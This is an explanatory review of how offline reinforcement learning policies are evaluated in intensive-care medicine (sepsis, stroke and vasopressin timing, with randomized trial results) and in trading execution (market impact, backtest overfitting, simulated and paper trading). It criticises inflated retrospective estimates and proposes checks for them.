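The best-known use of these methods is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They learned a policy for fluids and vasopressors from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They divided each stay into 4-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours. Clustering on 48 variables sorted patients into 750 states, and the policy chose among 25 combinations of doses. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise, though the test hospitals could supply data only on deaths in hospital.

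The team built 500 models from different clusterings. They scored each by weighted importance sampling on a fifth of the original admissions and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. At the test hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and would have had patients on a vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones.

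The score of 84.5 is suspiciously high. The team discounted rewards by 1% per step, and stays in the original data averaged about 14 steps, so a policy under which nobody died would score about 87. If stays at the test hospitals were about as long, the doctors' score corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% in the records, and the AI Clinician's score corresponds to a rate between 1% and 2%. Changes to fluids and vasopressors are very unlikely to prevent nine out of ten sepsis deaths.

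Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed in the published figures that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the evaluation leaves out the hard cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score, but it hardly affects the new policy's score if that policy would have chosen other doses.

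The weights let matching patients stand in for omitted patients in the same state, so the omission is not an error in itself. It becomes one if the state mixes sicker and healthier patients. Jeter and colleagues also objected to the 4-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover on a vasopressor, so the record seems to show a doctor giving the drug to someone with normal pressure.

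An attempt to recreate the work used 5,366 patients and one-hour time steps. For one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours, the recreated version recommended no treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model, trained on a group that excluded anyone who had not received both drugs, and that one patient is weak evidence. Those are fair objections. They also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They reported that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. Under the doctors' policy, their model predicted 22.47% mortality, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This is a good check of the model under that policy, but it is little evidence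 of the model's accuracy under a policy that doctors did not follow.

They attributed the no-drug result to the evaluation discarding every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician could not have the same bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. But their explanation implies that the weights failed to correct for how sick patients were. The same failure could favour any dose that doctors gave to healthier patients within a state.

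Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, had found similar problems earlier in 2018. They split their records at random 50 times, learned a policy from each training set and evaluated it on the rest. Without normalised weights, the estimates spread many orders of magnitude beyond the possible range of ±100. The learned policy seemed to do better than the doctors under a weighted doubly robust method, but the advantage disappeared under a weighted method that used no model. The estimates for random treatment and no treatment varied so widely that the researchers could not confidently distinguish those policies from the others.

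The policies were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the sorting of patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

Even a correct estimate would apply only if doctors followed the policy exactly. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues gave each of 86 intensive care doctors a series of written cases, some of which included the AI Clinician's suggestions. The suggestions changed fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour. Doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed the advice. In use, patients would get a mixture of the AI's policy and their doctors' own, and the 2018 evaluation did not estimate the value of that mixture.

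### Random doses that outscore doctors

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such evaluations can recognise plainly bad treatment. It compared ten policies on sepsis records using nine measures, three reward schemes and 13 groups of patients, for a total of 17,550 evaluations including repeated runs. The table gives some results for a reward based on an early-warning score, with higher values being better. The doctors' recorded average was −4.39.

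| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum dose of both drugs | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random doses score higher than the doctors, an imitation of the doctors, and both of these offline methods. The doubly robust scores are even less reliable, since they rank giving everyone the maximum dose far above what the doctors did. The imitation should score about the same as the doctors, so its estimate of −0.36 suggests a fault in the method.

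Luo and colleagues trace much of the problem to the estimates of how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. The weights divide by these probabilities, so patients whose doctors did something unusual get the largest weights, and the estimates were least accurate for those patients. Adjusting the probabilities to match observed frequencies, which researchers often recommend, made the largest weights even larger. The learned policies did score higher in some groups of patients and with other rewards. A study that reported only one measure and one reward could have reached almost any ranking.

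### Putting limits on what nobody tried

Some researchers use patient records to build a simulator, where they can calculate any policy's exact value. ICU-Sepsis is a widely used example with 713 patient states and 25 actions. It uses the records to estimate an action's effects in a state only if doctors took that action there more than 20 times. That covers 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations, and the software fills in the other 87% by assumption. By default, it assumes that a rare action works as well as the average of the well-recorded ones, but it can also be set to assume that a rare action kills the patient.

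Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, found that this choice can decide the result. Random treatment appears to save 78% of patients under the first rule, about the same as the doctors, and 1% under the second. They propose reporting both figures as an interval. The lower bound holds whatever the rare actions do, and the upper bound holds if rare actions are no better than the average of the common ones. They certify one policy as better than another only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

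For example, a version of BCQ restricted to well-recorded actions saves 80.3% of patients. An unrestricted version saves between 70.5% and 80.2%, so the restricted version is better. But if rare actions might be unusually good, the unrestricted version could save up to 83.8%, and we can't tell from the records which version is better.

Alif and colleagues applied this test to policies that 20 learning methods had produced from 50 simulated datasets. They could certify 46.3% of the comparisons that involved rare actions if they assumed that those actions had no hidden benefit, but only 6.6% without that assumption. On a sepsis simulator whose rules they knew exactly, none of 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. When they estimated the effects of common actions from simulated records, as a hospital would from real ones, about one in ten was wrong. The intervals also don't correct for confounding,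 so if the figures for common actions are biased, both ends of the interval can be wrong.

### What fixed time steps do to the evidence

Medical staff act at irregular times, but most researchers convert the records into regular time steps. Suppose a nurse finds high blood sugar at 1 p.m. and raises the insulin at 1:15 p.m. With 4-hour steps starting at noon, a common method matches the insulin to readings from before noon and treats the high reading as if it came after the insulin. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined intensive care records and found this reversal in more than 70% of cases where a high reading and the insulin increase that followed fell within the same step.

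Frost and colleagues then ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal tests. A trained program acted as a competent doctor and produced the records by making decisions at irregular intervals. They trained three offline methods on the original records, on a version with a decision every 10 minutes, and on versions with 2-hour and 4-hour steps. Each resulting policy then treated the virtual patients.

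Policies trained on 4-hour steps did worse than the program that had produced the records, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect this, and on the 2-hour and 4-hour data it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved. Its predictions were fairly accurate on the original records, but this may not hold for real patient records, because the simulator chose the timing of decisions at random, whereas a real doctor returns sooner to a patient who is getting worse.

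Shorter time steps only partly solve the problem. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same sepsis admissions, and the 1-hour and 2-hour policies did best overall with a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour. But they ranked the policies using weighted importance sampling on resampled records, and shorter steps make the weights more uneven because each patient's record contains more decisions.

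### A gain that came from how sick patients were

Rhee's stroke study used a registry from 20 Korean hospitals. Its main analysis covered 44,894 patients and six combinations of drugs to prevent clots and lower cholesterol. The outcome was disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The learned policy seemed to do better than the doctors. The estimate improved when Rhee added a penalty for patients getting worse in the first three days.

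Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment. The new reward was the difference between actual and predicted disability, and Rhee treated early worsening in the same way. Most of the gain disappeared after these changes.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
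| With a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Same, with predicted results subtracted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
| Same, with predicted results subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

Subtracting the same prediction from a patient's result under either policy should leave the difference between the policies unchanged. Its fall suggests that the evaluation had not properly adjusted for how sick patients were at the start. The one-year comparison shows the effect of subtraction more clearly, because the corrected three-month reward also dropped a bonus for good recovery and a penalty for death. Subtraction may also remove some real benefit, a loss that Rhee puts at up to 27%. Even the largest three-month gain was 6% of a one-point change on the disability scale, the smallest change that Rhee counts as clinically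 important.

The *E-value*, a standard check, did not reveal the distortion. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Rhee's approximate E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.37, which normally indicates a very robust finding. But the distortion came from recorded severity that had entered through the reward, which the E-value does not test for. The effective sample size was low enough to indicate a problem, at 0.21% of the records, equivalent to about 94 of the 44,894 patients.

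### What to demand of a retrospective claim

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five evaluated their policies only on past records, and three ran a prospective trial in people. Anyone asked to approve such a policy will therefore usually have only a retrospective estimate to judge.

- The effective sample size, as a number of patients. Rhee suggests a minimum of 10% of the records, but 10% of 500 patients is only 50. With a death rate near 20%, it takes about 1,500 effective patients to measure the rate to within two percentage points either way.
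- Scores for random treatment, no treatment and the maximum dose, from the same code. If any of them beats the doctors, the reviewer should disregard the new policy's score too. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, uses a check of this kind to choose an evaluation method for insulin dosing.
- The score that the method gives the doctors' own policy, next to the survival rate in the records. The two should be close.
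- Results from at least one weighting method and one model, each with an interval. Zhao also asks for comparison with simple clinical rules.
- A list, drawn up by doctors who work on the ward, of what they notice about patients that the records leave out. The team should then calculate how large an effect one of those factors would need to have to cancel the gain.
- The gain recalculated in two ways: with predicted outcomes subtracted from the reward, and with the worst plausible result for every action that has few records.
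- The original times of measurements and doses, and evidence that no state includes anything learned after the decision.
- A test on patients whom the team did not use to choose the policy, preferably from another hospital and a later year. The GLUCOSE insulin model lost more than two-thirds of its estimated advantage on such a test.

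## Testing a trading policy on past and simulated markets

A trading firm has more records to work with than a hospital, because orders finish quickly and exchanges log all of them. The records also help the firm work out what would have happened under another action, whereas medical records can't show how a particular patient would have done on a higher dose. For example, the order book, the list of all waiting offers to buy and sell, shows what a slightly larger sale would have fetched at that moment.

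Firms use these records for *backtests*, which run a trading policy on past market data. A good result can still be misleading, because the traders in the recording can't react to the policy's orders. Teams can also test so many policies on the same few years of data that one looks good by luck.

### Direct and indirect market impact

*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) divides market impact into two parts. *Direct impact* comes from using up orders already waiting in the market. Suppose buyers are waiting to buy 2,000 shares at $50.00, 2,000 at $49.99 and 1,000 at $49.98. A market order to sell 5,000 shares fills all of these bids at an average of $49.992 a share and leaves a lower best price for the next sale. A backtest can include this cost because the bids are in the data.

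*Indirect impact* comes from other traders changing what they do. Some may see the price fall and sell too, while buyers may wait for a lower price. A large limit order can have this effect before any of it trades, because it shows that someone wants to sell. Cheridito and Weiss note that historical data cannot show these reactions, and that many reinforcement learning studies model only direct impact or ignore impact.

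The usual cost formula comes from Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss (2001). Zaznov, Badii and colleagues (2026), in *TT-DAC-PS*, give its simplest version. For a firm that sells xₜ shares in minute t, it amounts to

price received = pₜ − c − h × xₜ

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ − k × xₜ + a random change.

Here pₜ is the market price and c is half the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The *temporary impact* h affects only the current sale, while the *permanent impact* k lowers the price for all later ones. Selling X shares in N equal pieces, one a minute, then costs on average

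cX + hX²/N + kX²(N − 1)/(2N).

Suppose a trader has a $10 million order to sell 200,000 shares at $50 each, and c is half a cent. Suppose also that selling everything in one minute would cost another 20 cents a share in temporary impact, that the whole order lowers the price permanently by 2 cents, and that the price moves at random by about 3 cents a minute.

| Time taken to sell | Average cost | Standard deviation of the cost |
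|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $41,000 | $0 |
| 30 minutes | $4,270 | $18,500 |
| 60 minutes | $3,630 | $26,500 |

Taking an hour instead of half an hour saves about $630 on average but adds $8,000 to the standard deviation. Almgren and Chriss choose the schedule that minimizes the average cost plus a penalty for its variance. The variance depends on how many shares remain unsold at each step. (*TT-DAC-PS* prints a formula based on the size of each trade instead, which would make an immediate sale the riskiest choice.)

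Real impact is not linear in the size of the order. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, cite evidence for a square-root law:

price change = Y × σ × √(Q/V),

where Q is the order size, V the average daily volume, σ the daily volatility and Y a constant, usually between 0.5 and 1. With Y = 1 and a volatility of 1.2%, an order for 0.5% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.085%. An order four times as large moves it twice as far. A linear formula fitted to small orders would predict four times as far.

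### The best of 100 backtests

Traders often judge an investment policy by its *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the interest on cash divided by the standard deviation of returns. A policy that beats cash by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual ratio of 1.

A one-year backtest measures this ratio with a standard error of about 1, so roughly one in six worthless policies will show a ratio above 1. If a team tests 100 independent worthless policies on one year of data, the best will show a ratio of about 2.5 on average. A team can easily reach 100 policies by running five learning algorithms from 20 random starting points each, though related policies raise the expected best ratio by less than independent ones do.

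The standard error of a measured Sharpe ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years of data. A policy with a true annual ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years, (1.96/1)² = 3.8, to have an even chance of passing a test at the usual 5% level, and nearly eight years to have an 80% chance. These figures assume a single policy chosen in advance. If 100 worthless policies are tested over four years, the best of them will typically show a ratio of about 1.25 and will beat the policy with a true ratio of 1 roughly two times in three.

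David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). It first estimates the ratio that the luckiest of N worthless policies would show:

SR₀ = S × [0.423 × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z(1 − 1/(eN))],

where S is the standard deviation of the ratios across all the trials, e is 2.718 and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 100 trials with S = 1, SR₀ is 2.53. The observed ratio SR then gives a confidence level,

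DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)].

Φ is the normal distribution function, T is the number of returns, and both ratios are per period, so daily returns need daily ratios. The skewness g₃ and kurtosis g₄ lower the confidence for policies that make many small gains and occasionally lose a lot. Suppose a policy shows an annual ratio of 2 over four years of daily returns that are close to normal. If it was the only policy tested, the confidence is above 99.9%. If it was the best of 100 policies whose ratios varied as much as they would by luck if all the policies were worthless, the confidence is 93%, below the usual 95%.

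Bailey and López de Prado, with Jonathan Borwein and Qiji Jim Zhu, also calculated how long a backtest must be for the number of policies tried. If a team tests about 45 independent policies on five years of data, the best is expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if all of them are worthless. With 100 policies, the team needs 6.4 years of data to keep that expected ratio from exceeding 1.

The four also proposed a check that uses the policies' actual returns. The team divides the history into, say, 16 blocks and considers all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them. Each time, it picks the policy that did best on the chosen eight and checks how that policy ranks on the other eight. The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the share of splits in which the chosen policy ranks in the bottom half on the other eight blocks.

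All of these methods need an honest record of what the team tried, and Zhu and Cai recommend logging every configuration. None of the methods detects a mistake that all the policies share. Zhu and Cai describe a machine learning study whose reported monthly excess return disappeared when other researchers matched the data to the dates when investors could have had it. Leaving market impact out of a backtest is the same kind of mistake.

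### How costs change which algorithm wins

Abbade and Costa trained five standard reinforcement learning algorithms to trade the shares in the NASDAQ 100 index. In one version, every trade cost a flat 0.10% of its value. In the other, the cost followed an Almgren-Chriss formula and rose with the trade's share of daily volume. The table gives total returns in the test period for agents that divided their money among the shares.

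| Algorithm | Flat fee | Almgren-Chriss costs |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 26% | 32% |
| PPO | 31% | 28% |
| A2C | about 30% | about 30% |
| SAC | 30% | 29% |
| DDPG | 28% | 27% |

TD3 went from last place to first. In a second task, where agents traded individual shares, PPO led under the flat fee with 34% but made only 25% under the other formula. TD3 rose from 24% to 30%.

The ranking is weak evidence. The returns cover about 1.6 years, and TD3's Sharpe ratio in the first task rose only from 0.9 to 1.1. Tuning used data up to January 2025, so it seems to have included the first several months of the test period. Each agent also appears to have faced the same costs in testing as in training, but a firm would want to know how an agent trained with the flat fee performs under realistic costs.

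The change in behaviour is more convincing. With its default settings, TD3 replaced 19% of its portfolio a day under the flat fee and paid about $200,000 a day in trading costs. Under the Almgren-Chriss formula, it replaced 1% a day and paid $8,000. A huge order costs the same per share as a small one under a flat fee, so an agent has no incentive to learn to place smaller orders.

### Replaying recorded markets

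In an early and influential use of reinforcement learning to execute orders, Nevmyvaka and colleagues (2006) had their program replace its whole remaining order at every step of the replay. Cheridito and Weiss point out that this ignores queue position. Exchanges generally fill the oldest order at a given price first, so the program would go to the back of the queue each time it replaced its order.

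Researchers still use replay. Zaznov and colleagues trained an agent on recorded order books for ten US shares and used the Almgren-Chriss formula to charge it for moving the price. They let the agent explore during training but turned exploration off for the test. They report that it had lower average costs than trading in equal slices, other fixed schedules and three standard learning algorithms. But the recorded trading volume stays the same however the agent trades, so replay is most believable for orders too small for other traders to notice.

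### Simulated traders that react

Cheridito and Weiss built a simulated market in which other traders respond. The first version has noise traders, who place and cancel orders at random. The second adds tactical traders, who buy when the order book holds more bids than offers and sell when it holds more offers. The third adds one large trader who buys or sells steadily throughout.

The agent had 150 seconds to sell and could change its orders every 15 seconds. It explored widely at the start of training and less as training went on, and the finished policy did not explore. The table gives results for an order of 60 lots, when about 100 lots normally traded in 150 seconds. Results are in *ticks* (the smallest price steps) per lot, measured from the best buying price at the start, and higher is better.

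| Other traders in the market | Whole order offered at once | Equal slices | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −1.09 | −1.40 | −0.72 |
| Noise and tactical traders | −3.36 | −0.96 | −0.25 |
| Noise, tactical and one large trader | −2.51 | −1.45 | +0.23 |

Which of the two simple policies is better depends on whether other traders react. Among noise traders, offering the whole order at once was better than slicing it. With tactical traders present, the large offer set off selling and cost more than three times as much as slicing. Someone who tested the policies without accounting for these reactions would have chosen the wrong one.

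The size of the learned policy's advantage is less informative, because Cheridito and Weiss wrote the rules that the other traders follow. They took the noise traders' order rates from published research but multiplied the cancellation rates by 100 to make the simulation faster. The agent trained separately for each market and order size, but a real trading desk can't choose which kind of market it will face. Real traders may also change how they trade after losing to the agent.

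### Queue-reactive models

A queue-reactive model simulates the order book directly instead of simulating separate traders, which keeps it closer to data. It treats the orders waiting at each price as a queue. New orders, cancellations and trades arrive at rates that depend on the queue's length, and researchers estimate those rates from a real market. When the queue at the best price runs out, the price may move and the book may refill around the new price. A large purchase therefore affects the book directly and also changes the flow of later orders.

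*Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) used a queue-reactive model fitted to data on France Télécom shares from 2010 to 2012. The agent had ten minutes to buy 25 units. Every 25 seconds it could buy everything on offer at the best price, half of it, or nothing. It trained on about 500,000 simulated orders, more than a desk with 100 orders a day would handle in 19 years.

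In 20,000 test orders, the agent's average cost was 0.259, or about one tick per unit. Buying in equal slices cost 0.365, and the best of the other simple rules cost 0.342. The result depended heavily on the agent's inputs and choices.

| Inputs | Choices | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time, units left, best selling price | All or nothing | 0.386 |
| Same, plus volume on offer at that price | All or nothing | 0.325 |
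| Same, plus volume bid for at the best buying price | All or nothing | 0.290 |
| Same | All, half or nothing | 0.259 |

With the fewest inputs, the agent did worse than equal slicing, which uses no market information.

Espana and colleagues also changed the two settings that control how the price moves and the book refills, without retraining the agent. The agent still beat the best simple rule by up to 27%. This is a useful check, but every test used the same type of model. In that model, the arrival rates depend only on the current length of each queue, and a price change caused by the agent has the same effect as any other. Simulated traders therefore can't detect that somebody buys every 25 seconds and raise the price in advance. Zhu and Cai recommend testing a policy in several plausible simulators, because a policy may succeed in one by exploiting its errors.

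### Paper trading

In *paper trading*, the program places orders based on live prices, but the orders go to a simulator instead of the exchange. If the team fixes the policy beforehand and keeps every result, no one can tune the policy to the test prices, because they don't exist yet. Paper trading also tests the data feed and the software under real conditions.

A test on past data doesn't show how the market would respond to the program's orders, because none of them reach it. The simulator also has to estimate which limit orders would have been filled. If 3,000 shares were ahead of the program's order and 2,000 traded at that price, the order would have been filled only if enough of the orders ahead had been cancelled. Optimistic estimates can make a losing policy look profitable.

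Paper trading is also slow because it runs in real time. Judging an investment policy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would still take about four years. Execution policies are much quicker to compare because every order gives a result. If real orders had the same average costs and variation as those in Espana and colleagues' simulation, about 575 orders per policy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the agent and equal slicing. But the orders would have to be real to include other traders' reactions.

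### Learning agents in live trading

Machine learning is common in live trading, but there is much less public evidence of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. In *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) describes its 2022 investigation of a sample of high-frequency trading firms. The firms used machine learning mainly to predict prices, and their algorithms could take only a limited range of actions. The regulator found no firms using reinforcement learning, although some said they might use it in the near future.

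Prediction models were already widespread. At four major firms, the AFM found that 80% to 100% of the trading algorithms for liquid, standardised products used machine learning. The sample was small and the findings are four years old. A later AFM survey of 323 institutions, *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), found that firms trading with their own money use AI to predict prices and optimise trading strategies. This could include reinforcement learning, or it could mean better forecasts for ordinary trading rules.

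The clearest public example of reinforcement learning in live trading is Aiden, the Canadian bank RBC's system for executing clients' share orders. It has been in use since October 2020, according to The TRADE's *RBC Capital Markets launches second algorithm on AI-based electronic trading platform*. *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, by the bank's research group, RBC Borealis, explains that Aiden could not go into the real market until it had learned to trade well, so the group trained it in a simulator built from historical data, sometimes with several agents competing against each other. Aiden chooses how aggressively to trade, and a separate program turns that choice into orders.

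It is less clear whether Aiden keeps learning in use. In Finextra's *RBC Capital Markets unveils algo for AI-based e-trading platform*, the bank says a later version gains experience "in real-time". RBC's launch statement in Markets Media describes a system that can learn from each of its previous actions. But the technical account describes no updates from live orders. It lists Aiden's own recent actions among its inputs, and a frozen policy with those inputs would also respond to what it had just done. A client could ask whether the network's weights change between orders, and who approves any changes.

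Cheridito and Weiss, Espana and colleagues, and Zaznov and colleagues all tested agents that had already stopped exploring, so their results are evidence about policies trained in simulation and then frozen. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) suggests that a policy trained in simulation could adapt further to live results, but the experiments with frozen agents don't show whether that would be safe or would reduce costs.

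Evidence that AI can choose profitable investments is weaker still. Zhu and Cai reviewed public research up to August 2026 and found few audited records of live trading with real money. They found no general type of AI system shown to earn lasting excess returns after costs across different market conditions. In one study they cite, researchers collected language models' share recommendations every day before the results were known, and portfolios based on them earned no statistically significant excess return. In another, hedge funds that used AI did better than other funds at first, but their advantage shrank over time. Zhu and Cai add that trading firms may be keeping better evidence private.

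## What randomized trials found about treatment rules learned from records

A randomized trial can show whether patients do better when a learned rule changes their treatment, which a retrospective estimate can't. Very few learned dosing rules have been tested this way. Two large sepsis trials published in 2026 did test treatment changes broadly like those learned policies would have made. One started the drug vasopressin earlier and the other gave less fluid and earlier vasopressors, but neither improved survival.

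### The OVISS rule

In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low even after the patient has received fluid. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine, a vasopressor. If that isn't enough, they may add vasopressin, a hormone that tightens blood vessels through a different mechanism. Guidelines set no firm threshold for adding it, so practice varies widely, and a learning agent can compare the different choices doctors made.

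In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide when to add vasopressin. They used the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and divided each record into one-hour steps, for up to 120 hours. At each step, the agent chose whether to start the drug. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ-failure score and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock.

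The researchers tested the finished rule on records of another 628 patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, which brought the total to 14,453 patients. The table compares the rule with what doctors did at the 227 hospitals.

| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
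| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median organ-failure score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule would have given vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients, which is a much bigger change than starting an hour sooner.

The rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' under weighted importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether the doctor's choice matched the rule's. The odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high when care matched, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the patients at the 227 hospitals died. If matching the rule caused that reduction in the odds, about 36% would die.

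No patient in the study received vasopressin because of the rule. Doctors gave the drug to 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it at some point, but only 338 of them (14%) started it in the hour the rule recommended. A patient who never got vasopressin still matched the rule in every hour when it recommended waiting, and patients may often have been less sick in those hours. The adjustment corrects for this only to the extent that the records show how sick each patient was.

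The odds ratio was also sensitive to the analysis settings. When the researchers lowered the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95, it changed to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The association was no longer statistically significant with two-hour time steps or with equal weight on each part of the reward.

The E-value was 1.46, so a fairly weak unrecorded factor could explain the whole result. For the upper end of the interval, 0.91, the E-value was about 1.27, so an even weaker factor could make the result non-significant. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon surgeons dealt with it, and either could plausibly have an effect that large.

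Earlier trials gave some reason to expect a benefit, but a smaller one. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes VASST, a trial that randomly assigned 778 patients to norepinephrine with or without vasopressin. Vasopressin did not improve survival overall. Among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% died within 28 days on vasopressin and 35.7% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading AI studies, cites pooled trials in which the relative risk of death on vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). It calls the OVISS benefit larger than expected and advises caution.

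Some readers were less cautious. CHEST Physician presented an association in old records as an effect of treatment in its headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*.

### The VASSPR trial

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, a trial that compared two fixed thresholds for adding vasopressin. Staff added it when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under the lower threshold, or 0.4 µg/kg/min under the higher one. Both thresholds are within ordinary practice.

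The trial ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital began with one of two thresholds, chosen at random, and switched to the other every month, so seasonal changes and differences between hospitals would affect both strategies about equally. Each patient stayed on the threshold in use when they entered the trial. An order in the electronic record told nurses to start vasopressin at the assigned dose, and the software prompted doctors who had left it out. Doctors could still choose another threshold or no vasopressin.

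Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients. They expected 33% to die within 28 days under the higher threshold, and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27.6%. JAMA published the results in October 2026. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 patients and found no benefit from starting vasopressin earlier. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that neither mortality nor other outcomes improved.

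A trial of this size can't rule out a small effect. With 3,959 patients, about a third of whom die, chance alone could shift the difference between the two groups' death rates by roughly three percentage points either way.

### Can both results be right?

VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule. Each VASSPR strategy depends only on the norepinephrine dose, whereas the OVISS rule also uses lactate, the organ-failure score and the time since shock began. A quarter of the starts the OVISS rule recommended came at a norepinephrine dose of 0.08 or less, and another quarter at 0.45 or more. For some patients, it would have recommended starting only after the dose had passed VASSPR's higher threshold.

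The trial does provide evidence on the simpler claim that earlier vasopressin saves lives. Its thresholds are on either side of the rule's median dose of 0.20, and the higher one is close to the doctors' median of 0.37. If starting earlier could alone produce most of the OVISS benefit, patients in the lower-threshold group should have had some of it.

The OVISS records give little support to simply starting vasopressin early. As a check on their method, Kalimouttou and colleagues analysed a rule that starts it in everyone two hours after shock begins. As they expected, they found no association with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30), which fits the VASSPR result. The learned rule could still help by choosing the right patients and moments.

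The learned rule would have to beat a good simple rule to support that possibility. The study compared three simple rules with the doctors' decisions, and all three did worse, but they were late or restrictive. They started vasopressin when lactate passed 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine passed 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when blood pressure was still low after 12 hours. None used a lower threshold like VASSPR's.

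Confounding is the most likely explanation for most of the gap. *Early Vasopressin Administration in Septic Shock* summarises a review of five randomized trials and ten observational studies. Early vasopressin was associated with lower mortality in the observational studies, but the randomized trials found no statistically significant reduction. Patients who receive vasopressin only once their norepinephrine dose is high are usually already deteriorating, so they would do worse even if timing made no difference.

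*When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, an article from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, describes a study in which patients who started vasopressin while receiving norepinephrine at 28 µg/min had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9 µg/min. After adjustment for severity, the time since shock began was not significantly associated with mortality.

Patients whose care matches a rule can also survive more often for reasons unrelated to the rule's quality. One hospital's protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, found that 30.6% of patients died when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. The association remained after adjustment. The OVISS rule would start half of its patients at 0.20 or below, where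 this protocol says to wait, yet in both studies the patients whose care matched the rule did better. Both rules may be good in their own setting, but care may also match a rule more often in patients who are easier to treat, as with the GLUCOSE insulin model. De Nadal warns that the study, which had only 155 patients, can't establish a cause.

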